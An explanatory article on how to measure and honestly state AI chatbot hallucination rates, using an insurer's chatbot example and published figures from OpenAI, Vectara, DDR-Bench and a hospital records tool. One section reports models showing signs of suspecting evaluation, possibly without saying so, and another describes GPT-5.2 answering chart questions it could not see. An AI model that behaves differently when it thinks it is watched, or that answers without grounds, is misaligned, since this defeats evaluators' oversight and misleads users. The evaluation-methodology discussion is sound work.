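| "This chatbot" | The dated model version, the instructions, the tools, and any second model that takes over some questions |
| "Text only" | Whether text that OCR has extracted from a scanned policy counts |
| "Under 20,000 tokens" | Whether the limit includes the instructions, the earlier conversation and the model's reasoning |
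| "Extended reasoning" | The exact effort setting |
| "Hallucinates" | Which errors count, and what happens to hedged statements |
| "Answers" | Whether abstentions count as answers |

A model's name alone doesn't identify a setup. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July 2026 and updated it in August. OpenAI explains in its notes on the update that it runs safety tests at the lowest reasoning settings, which most people use, and capability tests at maximum effort. Two results for "GPT-5.6" could therefore come from different versions at opposite ends of the effort scale.

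The insurer's chatbot does a grounded task, so a statement counts as a hallucination if the policy documents don't support it and the chatbot presents it as fact. An answer fails if it contains at least one such statement. An answer that says "Your policy covers burst pipes up to $10,000" fails if the limit is $5,000, even if the rest is right. The insurer counts hedged guesses separately, because "probably covered" can still mislead a customer. It divides the number of failed answers by the number of answers the chatbot gives, so that abstaining doesn't automatically lower the rate.

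### Choosing the questions

The questions should come from real customers. Staff tend to write clear test questions, while customers leave out which policy they have or ask about things the documents don't mention. The insurer could take a random sample of a month's conversations, leave out those with images or more than 20,000 tokens, and test one question from each.

A new setup has no conversations of its own, but its developer can test it on conversations with an earlier model. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI sampled past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5, had Sol write a new final reply to each, and used a model to label the results. The sample excluded conversations with images and conversations from users who had not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. OpenAI used this method to forecast prohibited content and misbehavior such as concealing uncertainty, rather than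 an overall hallucination rate.

OpenAI also tested the method by having GPT-5.5 replay its own conversations and comparing the results with its behavior in real use. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for prohibited content and 1.5 for misbehavior. An error of 1.5 would matter a great deal to the insurer, because a replayed rate of 0.4% could mean anything from about 0.27% to 0.6% in use. The method also misses errors that the new model would have made earlier in a conversation and then repeated, because the earlier replies come from the old model.

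A random sample contains few of the questions most likely to cause hallucinations, so the insurer also needs a separate hard set. It might include questions that rest on a false premise, questions for which the documents contain related information but no answer, and questions on which customers have reported wrong answers. OpenAI tests GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra on conversations in which users reported factual errors by earlier models, measuring how often the new model makes any error and how often it repeats the reported one. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says to expect much higher error rates on these conversations than in ordinary use. The insurer should therefore report results for the two sets separately.

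### Reporting abstentions and usefulness

With 2,000 independent answers, the claim holds at 95% confidence if at most four of them contain a hallucination. Suppose people check every answer against the policy documents and get these results:

| | Random sample | Hard set |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 2,400 | 300 |
| Complete answer, fully supported | 1,880 | 190 |
| Incomplete answer, fully supported | 117 | 38 |
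| Answer with a hallucination | 3 | 12 |
| Abstained, though the documents had the answer | 250 | 25 |
| Abstained, and the documents didn't have the answer | 150 | 35 |

In the random sample, 3 of the 2,000 answers contain a hallucination. That is a rate of 0.15%, with an upper bound of about 0.39%, so the claim passes. On the hard set the rate is 5%, so a customer with an unusual question is much more likely to get a false answer.

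The chatbot gives a complete, supported answer to 78% of the questions in the random sample. It abstains on 250 questions that it could have answered from the documents, so those customers have to phone the insurer. A chatbot that answered only the 600 easiest questions, without errors, would also have passed, but three-quarters of its customers would have had to phone.

### When the model suspects a test

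A model may behave differently if it suspects that it is being tested. When OpenAI replayed internal programming tasks with GPT-6 Astra, the model's reasoning showed signs that it suspected an evaluation in 9.6% of cases. The rate was 0.76% in the original work, which several models had done. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, found such signs in 50.6% of Astra's responses at maximum effort. It concluded that low rates of misbehavior in its tests were not substantial evidence about how the model would behave elsewhere.

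These tests checked for misbehavior and didn't measure whether a model's suspicion that it is being tested changes its hallucination rate. The rate could fall if the model expects a grader and checks its answer more carefully, or rise if it thinks the customer is fictional and takes less care. A model might also suspect a test without writing that down.

The insurer can reduce the risk by testing with customers' exact words, keeping the chatbot's normal instructions and not mentioning a score. After launch, it should check a random sample of live answers in the same way. If the live rate is clearly higher than the test rate, the insurer should withdraw the claim.

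### Why a low rate doesn't show what caused it

The test covered only the combination of short contexts, text input and extended reasoning. The insurer therefore can't credit the low rate to these features, because the chatbot might do equally well without them.

Comparing short and long conversations from real use wouldn't show whether length affects the hallucination rate either, because people ask different questions in them. Suppose the chatbot hallucinates on 0.1% of simple questions and 2% of complicated ones, whatever the length of the context. If 95% of questions in short conversations are simple, the hallucination rate there is about 0.2%. If only 40% are simple in long conversations, the rate is about 1.2%. Long conversations would have about six times the hallucination rate even though length had no effect. The same problem arises with images, since a customer who sends a photo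 of a damaged ceiling has a different kind of question from one who asks when a payment is due.

### Testing all three features together

To find out what each feature contributes, the insurer can ask the same questions in every combination of short or long context, text or images, and reasoning on or off. This is called a 2×2×2 factorial design, and it has eight conditions:

1. Choose 1,000 hard questions and, for each one, collect documents of under 20,000 tokens that contain the answer.
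2. Make a long version by adding other policy documents up to 100,000 tokens, without removing or contradicting the evidence.
3. Make page images of both versions.
4. Put each question to the same model version in all four formats, with reasoning off and then at the setting named in the claim.
5. Mix the 8,000 responses and grade them without telling the graders which condition each came from.

The insurer should divide the number of hallucinated answers by all 1,000 questions here, although the original claim divides by the number of answers given. If the chatbot declined to answer the hardest questions in only one condition, dividing by answers given would produce rates based on different sets of questions.

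A test can be smaller if it uses hard questions, because they produce more errors to compare. When a failure is very rare, even a large test produces few cases. OpenAI ran Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on the same 54,218 programming tasks and found serious misbehavior in only 34 tasks for Astra and 73 for Sol. But an effect on hard questions may not be the same size on ordinary ones.

Suppose the insurer finds these hallucination rates:

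| | Short text | Long text | Short images | Long images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning off | 4% | 6% | 7% | 9% |
| Reasoning on | 2% | 4% | 6% | 14% |

With reasoning off, the effects of long context and images add up. A long context adds 2 points whether the documents are text or images, and images add 3 points whether the context is short or long. With reasoning on, a long context still adds 2 points for text, but it adds 8 for images. Statisticians call it an *interaction* when the effect of one feature depends on another. The two effects differ by 6 points, with a margin of error of about 3 if errors are independent across conditions.

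In this example, reasoning has no effect when averaged over the four formats, but it halves the hallucination rate for short text and raises it by 5 points for long images. The insurer would therefore be right to turn it on for its text chatbot but wrong to recommend it for long scanned policies.

Whether two effects interact can depend on whether the tester measures them in percentage points or as ratios. With reasoning on, a long context raises the hallucination rate by four times as many points for images as for text, but it multiplies the rate by similar amounts, 2.3 for images and 2 for text. The effect of reasoning changes direction between short text and long images, so it depends on the format by either measure.

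The studies of length, images and reasoning mostly varied one feature at a time, and few measured hallucination in all the relevant conditions. But Kelly and colleagues found that extra reasoning helped much less on visual questions than on text, so an interaction of this kind is plausible. Even a full factorial test would not show that 20,000 tokens is a meaningful limit, because it includes only two lengths. To find where errors start to increase, the insurer would have to test several lengths in between.

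### What the insurer can justifiably claim

The results from the random sample would justify a statement like this:

> In November 2026, the insurer drew 2,400 text questions at random from English-language customer conversations of under 20,000 tokens. Version 3 of its chatbot, at high reasoning effort, answered 2,000 and abstained on 400. People checked every answer and found three that contained at least one statement the policy documents didn't support. For questions like these, the hallucination rate among answers given is below 0.4%, with 95% confidence.

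The statement doesn't attribute the rate to any feature, and it doesn't cover photos, long conversations or other languages. The insurer should publish the statement together with the 5% rate on the hard set.

The claim is no longer supported once the setup or the questions change. A new model version, new instructions or new policy documents could raise the rate. So could new users, for example if the insurer opens the chatbot to brokers, who ask more technical questions. Existing customers' questions can also change. After a major storm, many will ask about flood damage, which may be rare in a sample from a dry month.

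Each new test needs new questions. A sample of 600 answers with no hallucinations would support the claim that the rate is below 0.5%, but a chatbot with a true rate of 0.15% would pass that test only about 41% of the time.

### OpenAI's tests on ChatGPT conversations

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a test on prompts that resemble real ChatGPT conversations. A grading model with web access extracted the factual claims from each response and looked for major and minor errors. The models under test could also browse the web. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart from August 2025, gives the results:

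| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with a major incorrect claim | Correct claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

The reasoning model gpt-5-thinking made almost as many correct claims per response as o3, so its lower error rate doesn't come mainly from making fewer claims.

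The first two columns count different errors. The claim-level rate includes minor errors, but the response-level rate includes only major ones, so gpt-5-thinking's 4.8% is not the share of its responses with any error. At 7.2 correct claims per response and a 4.5% claim-level error rate, the model made about one incorrect claim for every three responses. If those errors were independent, about 29% of responses would contain at least one, though the true share could be much lower if errors cluster.

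To check the grader, OpenAI had people judge the claims the grader had extracted, and they agreed with it 75% of the time. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and found that the grader tended to catch real errors that people had missed, which is somewhat reassuring about the errors it flagged. But people saw only the extracted claims, so the check couldn't reveal false statements that the grader had left out. The 25% disagreement rate is also large compared with an error rate of 4.5%. The card doesn't give the number of conversations or a confidence interval for this test.

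The hallucination rates published for GPT-5 in August 2025 ranged from 0.7% to 40%, and the choice of questions made a large difference. Weights & Biases, a company that makes tools for AI developers, lists rates of 0.7%, 0.8% and 1.0% on three public sets of questions, compared with the 4.5% on ChatGPT prompts. The graders differed too, since OpenAI used o3 to check the public sets. On SimpleQA without web access, gpt-5-thinking answered 40% of the questions wrong.

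### The same model, measured four months later

OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports the same kind of test for GPT-5.2 in December 2025. The news site Aigazine gives the values, which include a new measurement of GPT-5:

| Model and date of test | Incorrect claims | Responses with a major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking, August 2025 | 4.5% | 4.8% |
| GPT-5 Thinking, December 2025 | 1.1% | 7.3% |
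| GPT-5.1 Thinking, December 2025 | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking, December 2025 | 0.8% | 5.8% |

Between August and December, GPT-5's claim-level rate fell by three-quarters while its response-level rate rose by half. A better model would normally improve on both. OpenAI may have used different prompts or a different grader. It may also have tested a newer version of GPT-5, since it compares new models with the latest versions of old ones. The two measurements of GPT-5 differ more than GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 do in the December test, so the fall from 4.5% to 0.8% is weak evidence of how much OpenAI's models improved.

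With browsing on, GPT-5.2 also had a hallucination rate below 1% in each of five areas, including law, finance and current events. That is presumably a rate per claim, not per response, since 5.8% of its responses overall contained a major error. A user who reads "below 1%" as the chance of receiving a false answer would greatly underestimate that chance. The 5.8% counts only major errors, and it is already more than ten times the limit in the insurer's claim.

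Other published figures for GPT-5.2 are higher. The blog post *GPT‑5.2* (stephenvantran.pages.dev, 2025), citing Mashable, gives an average hallucination rate of 10.9%, which falls when the model can browse. OpenAI says in its launch announcement that it tested GPT-5.2 at maximum reasoning effort with search on, and that the models it used to detect errors may make errors themselves.

GPT-5.2 did very badly on another test in the system card, in which OpenAI asked questions about charts without attaching the charts. When the prompt demanded a strict format, such as a single integer, GPT-5.2 attempted an answer 88.8% of the time, compared with 34.3% for GPT-5.1. With looser format requirements, GPT-5.2 did so 54% of the time. OpenAI says the model put following the format ahead of abstaining. A developer whose software demands a number in every response could have the same problem, even though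 GPT-5.2 has a low hallucination rate in ordinary conversations.

### Later figures that aren't comparable

OpenAI's system cards for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra don't give a comparable rate for ordinary conversations, because their factuality tests use conversations that users flagged. Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol on these, especially at very low reasoning settings. That is good evidence of improvement on hard cases, but it can't show whether Astra's rate in ordinary conversations is 5% or 0.5%.

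A relative improvement doesn't show that a model rarely hallucinates. Peters reports in *OpenAI says GPT-5.5 Instant reduces ChatGPT hallucinations by over 50%* that GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes prompts about medicine, law and finance. That could be a fall from 20% to 9.5% or from 1% to 0.475%.

The 4.2% that OpenAI published for Astra probably measures something narrower than factual error. OpenAI's launch post lists it in a table of alignment results as an "internal hallucination benchmark", and the text describes a "capability-hallucination evaluation" of misleading claims the model makes about its own capabilities. For example, a chatbot might say it has sent an email when it has no email tool. The post also says Astra is three times less likely than Sol to make such claims, which matches the ratio of Sol's 12.2% to Astra's 4.2%.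 The Next Web (2026) reported the 4.2% simply as Astra's hallucination rate, which could lead readers to apply it to questions about history or medicine.

### Vectara's leaderboard

Vectara, a company that sells retrieval software, runs a leaderboard for which models summarize articles. A model trained for the task then judges whether each summary is consistent with its article. The leaderboard therefore measures faithfulness to a short source, without requiring models to search or recall facts. In August 2025, TechRadar's *Tests reveal that ChatGPT-5 hallucinates less than GPT-4o did* gave hallucination rates of 1.4% for GPT-5, 2.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.8% for Grok 4. The lowest rate for any model on the original articles was 0.7%.

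A hallucination rate as low as 0.7% is hard to tell apart from grader error. On 1,000 articles, it would mean seven flagged summaries, but a grader that wrongly flagged 1% of sound summaries would produce about ten flags even if the model never hallucinated. Because of chance, seven flags in 1,000 are also compatible with an underlying rate anywhere from 0.3% to 1.4%. A model could also score well by copying a few safe sentences and leaving out the article's main point.

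Hallucination rates rose when Vectara switched to a new set of longer articles, so the 0.7% partly reflected the original articles and isn't a rate for summaries in general. We can't attribute the increase to length alone, because Vectara also changed which articles the models summarized. The newer set is more relevant to an office that wants summaries of long contracts, but neither set is a sample of that office's contracts.

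### DDR-Bench

*Hunt Instead of Wait* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) introduced DDR-Bench, a test of open-ended data analysis. A model receives a database and tools for querying it, but no question. It decides what to investigate and writes up its findings, called insights. The databases contain hospital records, data from wearable sensors, and company accounts.

To check whether models were using memorized information to do well on the test, the researchers sampled 1,850 insights from ten models and looked for *true* facts that the model couldn't have derived from its inputs. GPT-5.2's rate was 2.86% on hospital records and zero on the other two databases, an average of 0.95%.

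False statements don't count toward this rate. If a model misreads a falling trend as a rising one, which the researchers observed, its insight is wrong but isn't a hallucination by this definition. So the 0.95% rate doesn't show that GPT-5.2 is right 99% of the time when it analyzes data. Its insights also supported only about 37% of the facts on the benchmark's checklist, so it missed most of what the researchers considered worth finding. Claude 4.5 Sonnet did best on the checklist, with 48%, but had a hallucination rate of 4.08%.

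The sample is also small for such a low rate. The 1,850 insights cover ten models, or about 185 each. A rate of 2.86% on hospital records could be one hallucination in 35 insights or two in 70. If the 185 insights are independent, the upper bound on GPT-5.2's overall rate is about 2.5% with one hallucination and 3.4% with two. According to the paper's text, most models had a rate of zero and the others stayed below 5%, but in its table all ten averages are above zero and two are above 5%.

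The researchers describe a pattern that matters more than the average. Sometimes a query returned only part of a patient's medication list, and the model added other drugs that are common for the patient's condition. DDR-Bench counts an added drug as a hallucination only if the patient really was taking it. The rate therefore excludes the more dangerous error of listing a drug the patient wasn't taking.

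### The hospital records tool

A much higher rate was reported for a tool that doctors use with real patients. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) describes a preprint by Bodanki and colleagues about Epic IP Insights, which summarizes patients' records. The researchers studied 706 summaries from a seven-hospital system. They used 30 of them to develop an automated detector that splits each summary into small factual units and checks them. The detector flagged 11.79% of the 40,452 units in the 671 summaries that remained after development and validation.

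That is about seven flagged units in an average summary of 60. Unless a minority of summaries contain most of the flagged units, a doctor should expect at least one in nearly every summary. The researchers also regenerated 385 summaries, and only 37.9% had the same meaning as before.

The large number of units makes the 11.79% look more certain than it is. The researchers tested the detector against physicians' judgments on only five summaries, with 295 units, and the detector and physicians disagreed on nine of them. If they disagreed at the same rate across all the summaries, the true hallucination rate would be about 9% if every disagreement was a false alarm, and about 15% if every one was a missed hallucination. Five summaries are too few to tell which is closer, but either rate would be too high for a doctor to rely on the tool without checking.

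Yesil Science's claim that the AI "fabricated" nearly one in eight clinical facts goes further than the evidence. Some flagged units may be false alarms, and a rate alone doesn't distinguish an invented diagnosis from a trivial mistake about a date.

The rate also doesn't measure what the summaries leave out. The tool used an average of 5.8% of the available notes. A summary could accurately report a few recent notes, omit a serious allergy recorded in an older one, and still contain no hallucinations. Some of the unused notes are probably repetitive, so the 5.8% figure doesn't mean the summaries leave out 94% of the important information.

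The 11.79% and the 0.95% can't be used to compare the reliability of GPT-5.2 and the hospital tool, because DDR-Bench counts whole insights that contain a true but unsupported fact, while the hospital study counts small units with any unsupported content. The models, records and instructions also differ. To compare the two setups, a hospital would have to give both the same patients' notes and have the same people check the summaries.
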